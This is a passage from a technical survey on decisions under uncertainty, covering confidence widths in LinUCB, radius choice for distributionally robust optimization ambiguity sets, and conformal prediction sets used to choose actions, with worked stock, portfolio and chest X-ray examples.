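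Designers still have to choose α in this method, so δ is not automatically a true failure probability. If α is ten times too large, the penalty that would be right for a δ of 0.05 appears at a δ of 0.97. Adjusting δ during use can compensate for a poor α, which is a practical advantage, but δ is then no longer a literal failure probability.

Networks also make the count $n$ hard to estimate. Hong and colleagues found that their estimated state–action counts didn't separate familiar actions from unfamiliar ones well enough. Their practical version counts states instead, and its lower bounds may not hold for each action separately.

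### Does a bound have to be valid?

If tuned multipliers work better, the guarantee may not be what makes these algorithms succeed. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, prove a result of this kind for online linear bandits. The standard optimistic algorithm can succeed even when its confidence sets are far too small. At each round, the algorithm chooses the action $x$ with the highest

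$$x^\top\hat\theta_t+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}.$$

The usual theory sets α to a value β large enough for the true parameter vector to lie in every confidence set with probability 1−δ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues allow any fixed positive α. They assume that the set of available actions has a smoothly curved boundary, like a ball or an ellipsoid, with no corners or flat faces. With $d$ features and $T$ rounds, the total regret is then at most of order

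$$\frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{dT},$$

times a factor for the shape of the set and very slowly growing terms. Regret per round therefore falls towards zero for every α. The valid width β appears in the proof, but the algorithm never uses it.

The proof works because curvature forces exploration. On a ball, the chosen action points in the direction of the most optimistic parameter vector in the confidence set. If the data contain little information about a direction, the confidence set is long in that direction, which tilts the chosen action slightly towards it. Each tilt provides information, and the precision in the least-explored direction grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt t$. Errors in the parameters then shrink like $t^{-1/4}$. On a curved set, a small error in direction lowers the reward only in proportion to the square of the error, so the regret in round $t$ is of order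 $t^{-1/2}$, and the total over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$.

In a simulation with ten features and 16,300 rounds, regret was lowest when the confidence set had a quarter of its valid width. At that width, the set missed the true parameters in about three quarters of the rounds, but regret was about 40% lower than at the valid width. The theoretical bound is about twice as large at that width as at the valid width, so minimizing the bound would have led to a worse choice.

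The result can fail when the action set has corners, because a small tilt in the optimistic parameters doesn't change the chosen action at a corner as it would on a ball. Ben Yahmed and colleagues construct a diamond with corners $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm\tfrac12)$ and true parameters $(\tfrac14,1)$. The best action is $(0,\tfrac12)$, worth 0.5, while $(1,0)$ is worth 0.25. Before any data arrive, the bonus favors the longer actions, so the algorithm tries $(1,0)$ or its opposite, neither of which provides any information about the second parameter. If the noise has standard deviation 1/8 and α is at most 3/16, then in nearly half of all runs the algorithm never tries the best action and loses 0.25 in every round. A valid width here would be above 1.

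### What carries over to fixed data

The exploration argument doesn't apply to pessimism with a fixed dataset, because it depends on the algorithm's own choices producing new data that correct its errors.

A regret bound can still hold when the algorithm's penalty is not valid. For example, if a rule subtracts only a quarter of each valid half-width, the argument for the LCB rule limits its regret to $1.25\,b_*+0.75\,b_{\text{chosen}}$. The second term is large when the chosen option has few trials, and in sequential problems it adds up along the learned policy's path. A valid penalty therefore matters most when the data are very uneven, which is also when pessimism is most useful.

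A tuned penalty still ranks choices by uncertainty as the theory does, as long as the measure behind it tracks the true error. It penalizes poorly supported choices more than well-supported ones, which is often enough to avoid the worst mistakes. But it has no stated error probability δ. If a tuned rule gives a policy a pessimistic value of 0.56, nobody can say how often such values are too high, and Andrews and Chen's bound on the expected loss from adopting a recommendation cannot be calculated, because it depends on δ.

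An analyst who needs that probability has to get it separately. Conformal calibration can provide one for some tuned penalties. The analyst can also tune freely on one part of the data, then compute an off-policy lower bound on the finished policy's value from records not used in training or tuning. That bound is valid however the analyst found the policy, but over long horizons the importance weights can become so large that the bound is almost uninformative.

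## Ambiguity sets and how large to make them

A shop deciding how much stock to order has one record of past demand, and that record bears on every order it could place. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for such problems. The analyst estimates the distribution of the uncertain outcome, draws a set of other distributions around the estimate, and picks the decision with the best worst case over the set:

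$$\max_x\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal P_\rho}\ E_Q[f(x,\xi)].$$

Here $f(x,\xi)$ is the value of decision $x$ when the outcome is $\xi$, and $\mathcal P_\rho$ is the ambiguity set with radius $\rho$. The set is usually centred on the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $n$ observations probability $1/n$. At $\rho = 0$ the method picks the decision with the highest average value on past data. Much of the literature minimizes a cost instead, so the worst case is the highest expected cost.

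The idea dates from Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on stock ordering, which *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) credits as the start of the field. The set can take many shapes, and an analyst can even build one from a Bayesian posterior, but two families dominate.

### Reweighting outcomes or moving them

A divergence ball contains every reweighting of the observed outcomes whose divergence from equal weights is at most ρ. Common choices of divergence are chi-square and relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

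A Wasserstein ball moves the outcomes themselves. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn the first into the second:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ E_\pi\|\xi-\xi'\|,$$

where π runs over all joint distributions of ξ and ξ′ that have $P$ and $Q$ as their marginals. With ρ = 1, the worst case may raise every demand figure by one unit, or one figure in a hundred by 100 units.

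Divergence balls and Wasserstein balls differ in how they handle events missing from the data. The option from earlier usually earns about 0.70 but carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a reward of −500. If the data contain no such disaster, every distribution in a divergence ball of any size gives it zero probability. A Wasserstein ball can include the disaster, because moving a thousandth of the probability by 500 adds only 0.5 to the average distance. But a radius of 0.5 also lowers the worst-case average of a perfectly safe option by 0.5, if its rewards have as much room to fall.

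For Wasserstein balls, the penalty depends on how steeply the cost changes with the outcome. If the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit, the worst case exceeds the average by at most $\rho L$. It reaches that limit when outcomes are unbounded and the cost is piecewise linear. With squared costs and unbounded outcomes, the worst case is infinite for every positive radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show this by moving a tiny probability very far. Moving a share $\rho/d$ of the probability by a distance $d$ uses exactly the radius $\rho$ but adds $\rho d$ to the expected squared cost, which grows without limit as $d$ increases. Analysts therefore often use squared distances when costs are quadratic.

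### A small chi-square ball gives a lower confidence bound

Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the values of one decision on the $n$ records, with average $\bar v$ and variance $s^2$. A reweighting gives record $i$ a probability of $w_i/n$, where the weights are non-negative and average 1. The chi-square ball of radius ρ contains the reweightings with

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w_i-1)^2\le\rho.$$

Because the weights average 1, the mean under a reweighting is

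$$\frac1n\sum_i w_iv_i=\bar v+\frac1n\sum_i(w_i-1)(v_i-\bar v).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at least $-\sqrt{2\rho}\,s$. The weights $w_i=1-\sqrt{2\rho}\,(v_i-\bar v)/s$ reach this limit, provided that none of them is negative, which holds when ρ is small enough. The worst-case mean is then

$$\bar v-\sqrt{2\rho\,s^2}.$$

Setting $2\rho=z^2/n$ turns this into $\bar v-z\,s/\sqrt n$, the average minus $z$ standard errors. So choosing the radius of a chi-square ball is equivalent to choosing the penalty multiplier of an LCB.

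Suppose option A's average of 0.70 came from 70 successes and 30 failures. For a one-sided 95% bound, $z$ is 1.64 and ρ is 0.0135. The worst reweighting multiplies the weight of each success by 0.89 and of each failure by 1.25, which lowers the success rate to 0.625. This chi-square bound is higher than Hoeffding's one-sided bound of 0.578 because it uses the observed variance, but its 95% coverage is only approximate and needs a reasonably large sample.

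Options A and B have separate records of different lengths, so each would need its own ball. When all decisions share one dataset, as in the stock problem, $n$ is the same for all, so the penalty favours decisions with steadier values rather than those with more data.

### Making the set contain the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set the radius so that the Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1−δ. As with any confidence set, the worst case is then a valid bound for every decision at once. If the outcome has $m$ dimensions and very large values are exponentially rare, the radius is

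$$\rho=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)}$$

for large enough $n$, with a slightly different formula when $m=2$. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the tails.

In one dimension the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but above two dimensions it shrinks like $n^{-1/m}$.

| Dimensions of the outcome | Data needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as much |
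| 3 | 8 times |
| 5 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times |
| 40 | about a trillion times |

The radius shrinks slowly in high dimensions because the observations have to represent the whole distribution. Cutting each side of a ten-dimensional cube in half produces 1,024 boxes, so a thousand observations average about one per box. Halving the sides again would take about a million observations to keep that average. An investor with 40 assets could never collect enough data to shrink the radius noticeably.

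The failure probability δ has little effect on the radius by comparison. In ten dimensions, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases the radius by less than 5% if $c_1$ is at least 1.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that this radius makes decisions too conservative in practice. The constants make the ball larger than it needs to be, and the formula uses nothing from the data except the sample size. Even a ball that does not contain the true distribution can give a valid bound. They recommend setting the radius by bootstrap or cross-validation instead.

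*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) describes a bootstrap method for setting the radius when planning under rare extreme events. The method measures the Wasserstein distance between each resampled dataset and the original, then takes the 1−δ quantile of these distances as the radius. This adapts to the data, but it can seriously understate the distance to a continuous distribution. A resampled dataset contains about 63% of the original points, so only about 37% of the probability has to move, whereas turning the original points into a continuous distribution requires moving nearly all of it. A bootstrap also measures only random variation. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which uses a bootstrap to judge a fitted correction curve, notes that it doesn't account for systematic bias from smoothing.

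A divergence ball around the data cannot meet the containment standard when outcomes are continuous. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a Kullback–Leibler ball then contains the true distribution with probability zero, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to any single observed value. The same is true of the chi-square ball. Yet its worst case is still a good lower confidence bound, so containment must be a stronger requirement than a decision maker needs.

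### Bounding only the value of the decision

Guo (2026) shows formally in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* that the radius needed for the bound is never larger than that needed for containment, since containment always gives a valid bound. The radius needed for the bound can also be much smaller.

The difference is easy to calculate for a chi-square ball if the outcome has a fixed number $K$ of possible values. In large samples, $2\rho n$ must equal a quantile of the chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom for the ball to contain the true distribution, but only $z^2$ to bound the mean of one decision. At δ = 0.05 the penalties are as follows.

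| What the ball has to do | Penalty in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Bound the mean of one decision | 1.6 |
| Contain the distribution, 10 possible outcomes | 4.1 |
| Contain the distribution, 50 possible outcomes | 8.1 |

The larger penalties cover every possible function of the outcome at once, which is useful if many different decisions will rely on the same ball but excessive for a single problem.

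The small radius comes from Art Owen's method of empirical likelihood. For each candidate mean, the method finds the smallest reweighting of the data that produces it, then keeps the means that require little reweighting. John Duchi, Peter Glynn and Hongseok Namkoong extended the theory from means to optimization problems and obtained confidence intervals for the best achievable value. Henry Lam used related ideas to find the divergence ball size that gives the best statistical guarantee.

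The 1.6 in the table applies to a decision fixed in advance. Choosing the decision on the same data adds bias from the optimizer's curse. If decisions vary smoothly and one is clearly best, this bias shrinks like $1/n$, as in the squared-distance example for the Optimizer's Information Criterion, so for large $n$ it is negligible next to a penalty that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. With many separate options of similar value, the analyst still needs the simultaneous bounds described earlier.

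José Blanchet and co-authors found the first general rule for setting the radius of a Wasserstein ball that avoids the problem of dimension. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) explains that, under their rule, the ball has to contain some distribution under which the truly best decision would also be best, but this need not be the true distribution. The analyst works out how far the empirical distribution is from the nearest such distribution and sets the radius at a high quantile of this distance.

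Estimating a mean shows how this helps. If the loss is the squared distance between the decision and the outcome, the best decision is the true mean μ. Any distribution with mean μ has the same best decision, and the nearest such distribution is the data shifted by $\mu-\bar\xi$, where $\bar\xi$ is the average outcome in the data. The required radius is therefore a quantile of $\|\bar\xi-\mu\|$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in any fixed dimension. If the outcome has ten independent components of variance 1, the radius is about 0.135 with 1,000 records at δ = 0.05, and half that with 4,000. However, the method gives a confidence region for the best decision rather than a bound on the chosen decision's loss, and this guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

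Gao proves a bound on cost that holds for finite samples. Under conditions on the tails of the true distribution and the smoothness of the costs, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, is enough for

$$\text{true cost}\le\text{worst-case cost}+\epsilon_n$$

to hold for all decisions simultaneously with high probability, where $\epsilon_n$ is of order $1/n$. The argument rests on steepness. The worst case over a Wasserstein ball is roughly the average cost plus ρ times a measure of how steeply the cost varies with the outcome. The same steepness limits how far an average over $n$ records can stray from its true value, and that error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the dimension. A penalty proportional to steepness is therefore about the right size for each decision. In ten dimensions, halving Gao's radius takes about four times the data instead of a thousand times. But like many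 of the theorems on penalties in reinforcement learning, this one describes growth rates better than it supplies a number to use.

### A set built around one bound

Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, reduce the whole problem of choosing a radius to bounding a single average. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the data in two and use the first part to find a promising decision $\bar x$.
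2. On the second part, compute an upper confidence bound $a$ on the expected cost of $\bar x$, for example with Hoeffding's inequality.
3. Take as the ambiguity set every distribution under which $\bar x$ costs at most $a$ on average.
4. Choose the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over this set.

The set contains the true distribution exactly when the bound on $\bar x$ holds, so the final decision has a guarantee with the same δ. That guarantee is never worse than $a$, as in Andrews and Chen's proof about certified decisions, which uses the same construction. The set may include distributions that look nothing like the data, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as $\bar x$ would have a low loss under them.

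The method requires a finite list of possible outcomes, and splitting the data leaves fewer records for each part. Schuurmans and Patrinos suggest a rule of thumb that puts 3 of 20 records, 44 of 100 or 741 of 1,000 into the first part. The bound is loose when there are few records, so it gets most of the data. Once there are enough records to make it tight, finding a better $\bar x$ helps more.

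### The sense in which such sets are optimal

Bart Van Parys, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn asked whether another kind of method could give lower cost estimates with equal reliability. They considered all methods that turn the empirical distribution into an estimated cost for each decision. They defined disappointment as the event that the true expected cost exceeds the estimate, and required its probability to fall at least as fast as $e^{-rn}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, whatever the true distribution.

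Among the methods that meet this requirement, taking the worst case over a relative-entropy ball of radius $r$ gives the lowest estimates. The ball consists of all distributions from which the data diverge by at most $r$. This divergence is in the opposite direction from the one used for the reweighting balls above, so distributions in the ball can assign probability to unobserved outcomes.

The requirement is demanding because, with $r$ fixed, the failure probability must fall exponentially as $n$ grows, so the penalty never shrinks. For a fixed δ, one could set $r=\log(1/\delta)/n$, which gives a penalty of about $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}$ standard errors. At δ = 0.05 the penalty is 2.4 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary normal bound. At δ = $10^{-6}$ it is 5.3, compared with 4.8. The ball is therefore close to the smallest possible for very rare failures, but about 50% too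 large at the conventional 5% level.

### Choosing the radius by estimated performance

The third approach ignores coverage and asks how well the decisions turn out. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study a version of DRO that charges for divergence instead of limiting it:

$$\max_x\ \min_Q\ \Big\{E_Q[f(x,Y)]+\frac1\eta D(Q\,|\,P_n)\Big\}.$$

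$Y$ is the uncertain outcome, $P_n$ is the empirical distribution, $D$ is the divergence and η is the amount of robustness, with η = 0 meaning none. If $D$ is relative entropy and η is small, the inner minimum is close to the mean reward minus η/2 times the variance of the reward. With a ball, the penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation instead, but for each ball some value of η leads to the same decision.

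Their main theorem is that a little robustness reduces the variance of future rewards much more than it changes the mean. The mean is flat near the decision that maximizes it, so a small step away lowers it very little, while the variance usually has a slope there. Suppose decision $x$ has an expected reward of $-x^2$ and a variance of $(1-x)^2$. Moving from $x=0$, which maximizes the mean, to $x=0.1$ lowers the mean by 0.01 and the variance by 0.19. With finite data, robustness also shifts the mean by a small amount of order η/$n$ in either direction, so it sometimes raises the mean slightly.

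They estimate both effects with the bootstrap. For each resampled dataset, they solve the problem at several values of η and evaluate the decisions on the original data. Averaging over resamples gives a curve of mean against variance. The table shows results for a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer samples, where the reward is the log-likelihood, and for a portfolio of ten industries based on 50 months of returns.

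| Problem | η | Mean reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.2 | 1.1% better | 33% lower |
| Logistic regression | 0.4 | about the same | almost 40% lower |
| Portfolio | 3 | 0.07% worse | 42% lower |

Tuning η on the estimated mean alone, as people usually do with cross-validation, would select η = 0.2 for the regression. For the portfolio it would select η = 0, which means no robustness, even though 50 months of data are too little to estimate the joint distribution of ten returns well.

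In the portfolio problem, by contrast, conventional confidence levels made the ball too large. Gotoh and colleagues consider an η between 2 and 5 reasonable, but balls with 90%, 95% and 99% coverage correspond to values of 55, 58 and 63. In three later 50-month periods, the portfolios from these balls had low variance but substantially lower expected utility.

This is stronger evidence against sizing the ball for 95% containment than against using 95% bounds. Gotoh and colleagues size the ball to contain a distribution over all 50 monthly records, which by the calculation above means a penalty of roughly eight standard errors. The small-ball formula isn't accurate at that size, but it gives the scale. A ball sized only to bound the mean would have a penalty of 1.6 standard errors. If the monthly utility has a standard deviation of 0.04, which is plausible for shares, that smaller ball corresponds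 to an η of about 6, just above the range they recommend.

The value of reducing variance depends on why one cares about it. Most of the variance comes from variation in the future outcome, which would remain even if the analyst knew the true distribution. Reducing it is therefore closer to ordinary caution about risk than to protection against having too little data. The investor's utility function already includes some aversion to risk, so someone who fully accepts that function has no further reason to give up expected utility for lower variance. Gotoh and colleagues would reply that a reward with a wide spread is also more sensitive to errors in the model, particularly in its tails. Either way, choosing a point on the curve requires a judgment about the trade-off, and the chosen η does not come with a failure probability.

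Sets with low coverage can also give good results in an older form of robust optimization, which takes the worst case over a set of parameter values instead of a set of distributions. In a knapsack problem in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026), the sets that gave good results on new data contained none of the training points. The only notable benefit of enlarging them was less variable performance.

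Gotoh and colleagues also describe a method that avoids choosing a radius. The decision maker names a target, and the analyst picks the decision that still meets it under the largest radius. Suppose A and B both have success-or-failure rewards. If the target is 0.60, A still meets it after a penalty of up to 2.2 standard errors, compared with 0.8 for B, so the analyst picks A. Lowering the target to 0.50 raises those limits to 4.4 for A and 4.9 for B, so the analyst picks B. Someone with a real threshold, such as a budget that must break even, may find a target much easier to state than a δ.

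### When the radius makes no difference

Checking whether the radius affects the decision is worthwhile before calibrating it carefully. Guo tests a stock problem in which each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 4. The steepest slope of the cost is 4 for every order. If demand is unbounded, a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ therefore adds the same $4\rho$ to the cost of every order, so the radius changes the guarantee but not the best order.

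In portfolio problems, the result depends on how the distance combines changes in different assets' returns. The next table shows the penalty for putting all the money into one of 20 assets and for dividing it equally among them, when the cost is the negative of the return.

| Distance between two sets of returns | One asset | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any asset | ρ | ρ |
| Euclidean distance | ρ | 0.22ρ |
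| Sum of the changes | ρ | 0.05ρ |

With the first distance, all 20 returns can fall by ρ together and the distance is no larger than if only one did, so spreading the money gives no protection. *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) identifies this case, where the robust term is the same for every allocation. With the other two distances, a larger radius pushes the investor towards an equal split. Two analysts with the same data, δ and ρ can therefore hold very different portfolios if they measure distance differently.

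### Learned and local radii

Recent work tries to predict the right radius instead of deriving one. Guo trains one model to predict the outcome distribution, which becomes the centre of the ball, and another to predict how far that centre is from the truth. Guo then uses conformal prediction to adjust the radius, based on the errors on separate calibration problems. The target was 95% containment in both the stock problem and a portfolio of five assets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two methods in its title as ways to estimate a quantile.

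| Rule for the radius | Stock: containment | Stock: mean radius | Stock: regret | Portfolio: containment | Portfolio: mean radius | Portfolio: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, centred on the data | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 | 0% | 0.03 | 0.0033 |
| Learned | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 | 80.9% | 0.13 | 0.0033 |
| Learned and corrected | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 | 95.3% | 0.14 | 0.0033 |
| Fixed, with learned centre | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 | 100% | 1.12 | 0.0033 |

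The correction brought containment close to the target in both problems, but it didn't improve the decisions. In the stock problem, the radius cannot affect the order, so the higher regret of the last three rules comes from the learned centre. The portfolio figures for containment rely on an approximate distance, which was off by about 25% on average in a small check. Even so, they show that a bound can hold without containment. The bootstrap ball never contained the true distribution, yet under all four rules the worst case was above the true cost of the chosen portfolio in every test.

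The radius can also vary over time. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) predicts a new radius each day from recent returns and volatility, and tests this method on 20 large US shares over 515 trading days. The predicted radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius tuned on earlier data. The annual return was 26.3% with the predicted radius and 27.5% with the fixed one, and the Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 1.30 and 1.34. These differences could easily be chance. The predicted radius covered the forecast error on 75.5% of days, short of the 90% target, because training also rewarded small radii and good returns. When Guo removed the reward for coverage, the radius fell to 1 and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year. Rewarding coverage clearly helped here, even though the portfolio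 earned good returns without meeting the coverage target.

Where the ambiguity set was centred mattered far more than how its radius was set. A portfolio chosen using a ball centred on historical returns earned 4.6% a year, less than an equally weighted portfolio.

An ordinary Wasserstein ball has one budget for moving probability, its radius, and the worst case can use all of it wherever that does the most damage. *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) gives each region a separate budget. The paper places two fire stations in a simulated city with three regions, and each station is responsible for only part of the area. At a confidence level of 70%, the single budget is 0.319 and the local budgets are 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. The local budgets add up to more, but no region can use more than its own. Over 100 simulated datasets,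 the local sets led to a lower true cost than the ordinary ball in 93% of cases for one station and 68% for the other.

Papagoudis and Boskos found these budgets by simulating data from a family of distributions that they knew contained the true one. An analyst with only real records would have to assume such a family. Papagoudis and Boskos leave guarantees that don't need this assumption to future work. All the rules in this section also assume that the records are independent and come from the population that the decision will affect. A radius calculated from those records covers sampling error, but analysts need other information to allow for later changes in the population.

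## Conformal prediction sets as inputs to decisions

A conformal prediction set is a set of possible outcomes, not of distributions like an ambiguity set. The analyst builds it to include the next outcome, such as tomorrow's demand or a patient's diagnosis, with a chosen frequency. The method works with any prediction model, even a bad one, and assumes nothing about the shape or range of the errors. Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, trace the method to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik.

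### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a shop has a model that predicts daily demand. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. Hold out some records that the model did not see in training. The shop holds out 19 days.
2. Score the model's error on each one, for example by its absolute size. In order, the shop's errors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 19, 21, 24 and 41 units.
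3. With $n$ held-out records, take the score in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. For δ = 0.10 this is the 18th score, 24.
4. Include every outcome whose score would be no larger. If the model predicts a demand of 100 for tomorrow, the set runs from 76 to 124.

The $n+1$ in the third step counts tomorrow as a twentieth day. If the 20 days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, tomorrow's error has the same chance of taking each of the 20 ranks. It is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. In general,

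$$1-\delta\le P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\le 1-\delta+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $X$ is what the model knows about the new case, $Y$ is its outcome and $C(X)$ is the set. The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. Independent draws from one fixed process are exchangeable, but days with a rising trend are not. With 19 records, a δ of 0.01 calls for the 20th score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible outcome.

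The 90% probability is an average over possible calibration datasets. If the days are independent, about one in twenty sets of 19 days gives a true coverage below 77%. With 1,000 held-out records, the true coverage is rarely more than two percentage points from 90%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over cases. A 90% set could cover 95% of outcomes on six days of the week and only 60% on the seventh. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual case from a finite sample.

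### Covering an outcome or an average

A lower confidence bound applies to an expected value, while a prediction set covers a single future outcome. Option A succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, and its one-sided lower bound at δ = 0.05 was 0.578. More data would reduce uncertainty about the average, and the bound would rise towards the true success rate. A 95% prediction set for A's next reward has to contain both 0 and 1, so its lower end stays at 0 however much data there is, because more data cannot remove the chance that the next trial fails.

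Covering the outcome also does not protect the average. A 95% prediction set can always leave out the one-in-a-thousand disaster described earlier, however much that disaster lowers the average.

### From a set to an action

The usual rule chooses the action with the best worst case over the set:

$$a(x)=\arg\max_a\ \min_{y\in C(x)}u(a,y),$$

where $u(a,y)$ is the utility of action $a$ if the outcome is $y$. Whenever the set contains the true outcome, the utility is at least the worst value in the set. That value is therefore a certificate like those of Andrews and Chen, but for the result of a single case.

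Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, apply the rule to chest X-rays with these utilities:

| Diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy and a 10% chance of having COVID-19. Taking no action has an expected utility of 9.0, compared with 4.4 for more tests. A 95% set must contain both diagnoses, so the rule calls for more tests, which guarantee a utility of at least 4. A 90% set can leave out COVID-19, and the rule then calls for no action.

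Kiyani and colleagues identify the kind of agent for whom this rule makes sense. The agent chooses a policy $a(x)$ and a guaranteed utility $\nu(x)$ for each case, and solves

$$\max\ E[\nu(X)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(u(a(X),Y)\ge\nu(X)\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

In a single case with known probabilities, the best guarantee is a quantile of the utility, called value at risk in finance. The main theorem is that this agent loses nothing by relying on prediction sets. The proof works like Andrews and Chen's, with outcomes in place of states of the world. For the best policy, the outcomes with $u(a(x),y)\ge\nu(x)$ form a set with the required coverage, and applying the worst-case rule to that set guarantees utility of at least $\nu(x)$.

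### Sets that maximize the guarantee

The best sets for this agent treat coverage as a budget. Let $\theta(x,t)$ be the highest utility that some action reaches with probability at least $t$ in case $x$. The agent chooses a coverage $t(x)$ for each case so that the average is $1-\delta$ and the average of $\theta(x,t(x))$ is as high as possible. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a single number β, which acts as a price for coverage, determines the solution:

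$$t(x)=\arg\max_{s\in[0,1]}\{\theta(x,s)+\beta s\}.$$

The set for case $x$ then contains the outcomes for which the chosen action gives at least $\theta(x,t(x))$. In practice, a model's predicted probabilities replace the true ones, and held-out data determine β. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the guaranteed utilities are then lower than they could be.

In their X-ray experiment, choosing the action with the highest expected utility left over 60% of COVID-19 patients without any action. Their method reduced this share to below 10% at δ = 0.02, while average utility fell by less than 5%. In a film recommendation task at δ = 0.05, it cut recommendations of films the user disliked by 75% but lowered average utility by 15%.

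### How an average can hide the dangerous cases

Because coverage is only required on average, the method's permitted errors can all fall on patients who receive the same action. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are like the one above, with a 10% chance of COVID-19, and the other half certainly have pneumonia. At δ = 0.05, the best sets contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time for the first group and always for the second. Both groups then have a guaranteed utility of 10, and average coverage is exactly 95%.

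The guarantee fails only for COVID-19 patients whom the clinic sends home. It fails for 10% of the patients for whom the clinic takes no action, twice the stated rate. If the clinic tests all of these patients instead, every action meets the 95% standard, and the average guarantee falls from 10 to 7.

*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires coverage of at least 1−δ among the cases that receive each action. This is harder than covering groups fixed in advance, because changing the prediction sets also changes which cases receive which action. The algorithm gives coverage a separate weight for each action and calibrates all the weights together.

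They prove that the sets lead to a policy with the required guarantee, but not that it is the best such policy. The sets may also be much larger than necessary for rare actions, because the upper limit on coverage is loose. It exceeds 1−δ by the number of actions divided by $(n+1)$ times the action's frequency. With four actions, 2,000 records and an action used in 1% of cases, the excess is about 0.20. For common choices of δ, such as 0.1, the limit is then above 1 and doesn't restrict coverage.

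The next table compares their method with the earlier one on the X-ray data at δ = 0.05. They selected the rarely used action in the second row for a stress test.

| Result | Average guarantee | Guarantee for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Coverage for a rarely used action | 87.1% | 92.7% |
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| Average number of diagnoses in the set | 3.25 | 3.37 |
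| Patients who receive no action | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Patients sent for more tests | 68.4% | 91.3% |

Critical errors fell by more than 90%, although coverage for the rare action was still below the target. The last two rows suggest that the method is excessively cautious, though Zhu and colleagues cite the small increase in set size as evidence that it isn't. Testing has a utility of at least 4 for every diagnosis, and much of the improvement probably comes from testing nearly everyone. Whether that is good medicine depends on the utility table, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT.

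### When the action changes the outcome

A patient's diagnosis doesn't depend on which treatment the doctor chooses, but recovery does. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) therefore builds a separate set for the outcome of each action. Even if each set covers its outcome 95% of the time, the set for the chosen action may do so less often, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Suppose the set for drug 1 is too optimistic for 5% of patients, and the set for drug 2 is too optimistic for a different 5%. The worst-case rule picks the drug whose worst case looks better, so it may pick the drug with the overly optimistic set in both groups and fail for 10% of patients.

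The agent needs coverage of the outcome of the action it chooses. To obtain it, Zheng and Jin learn the policy on one part of the data and fix it before calibration. They then calibrate on records in which the logged action matches the policy's choice, weighting each record by one over the probability of that action. The proof assumes independent records and known action probabilities.

### Losses outside the set and the choice of δ

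The agent in Kiyani and colleagues' theorem doesn't care how bad the outcomes outside the set are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider one who minimizes expected loss instead. For a given action, let $\ell_{\text{in}}$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ be the largest losses inside and outside the set. If the set covers the outcome with probability at least 1−δ, the worst possible expected loss is

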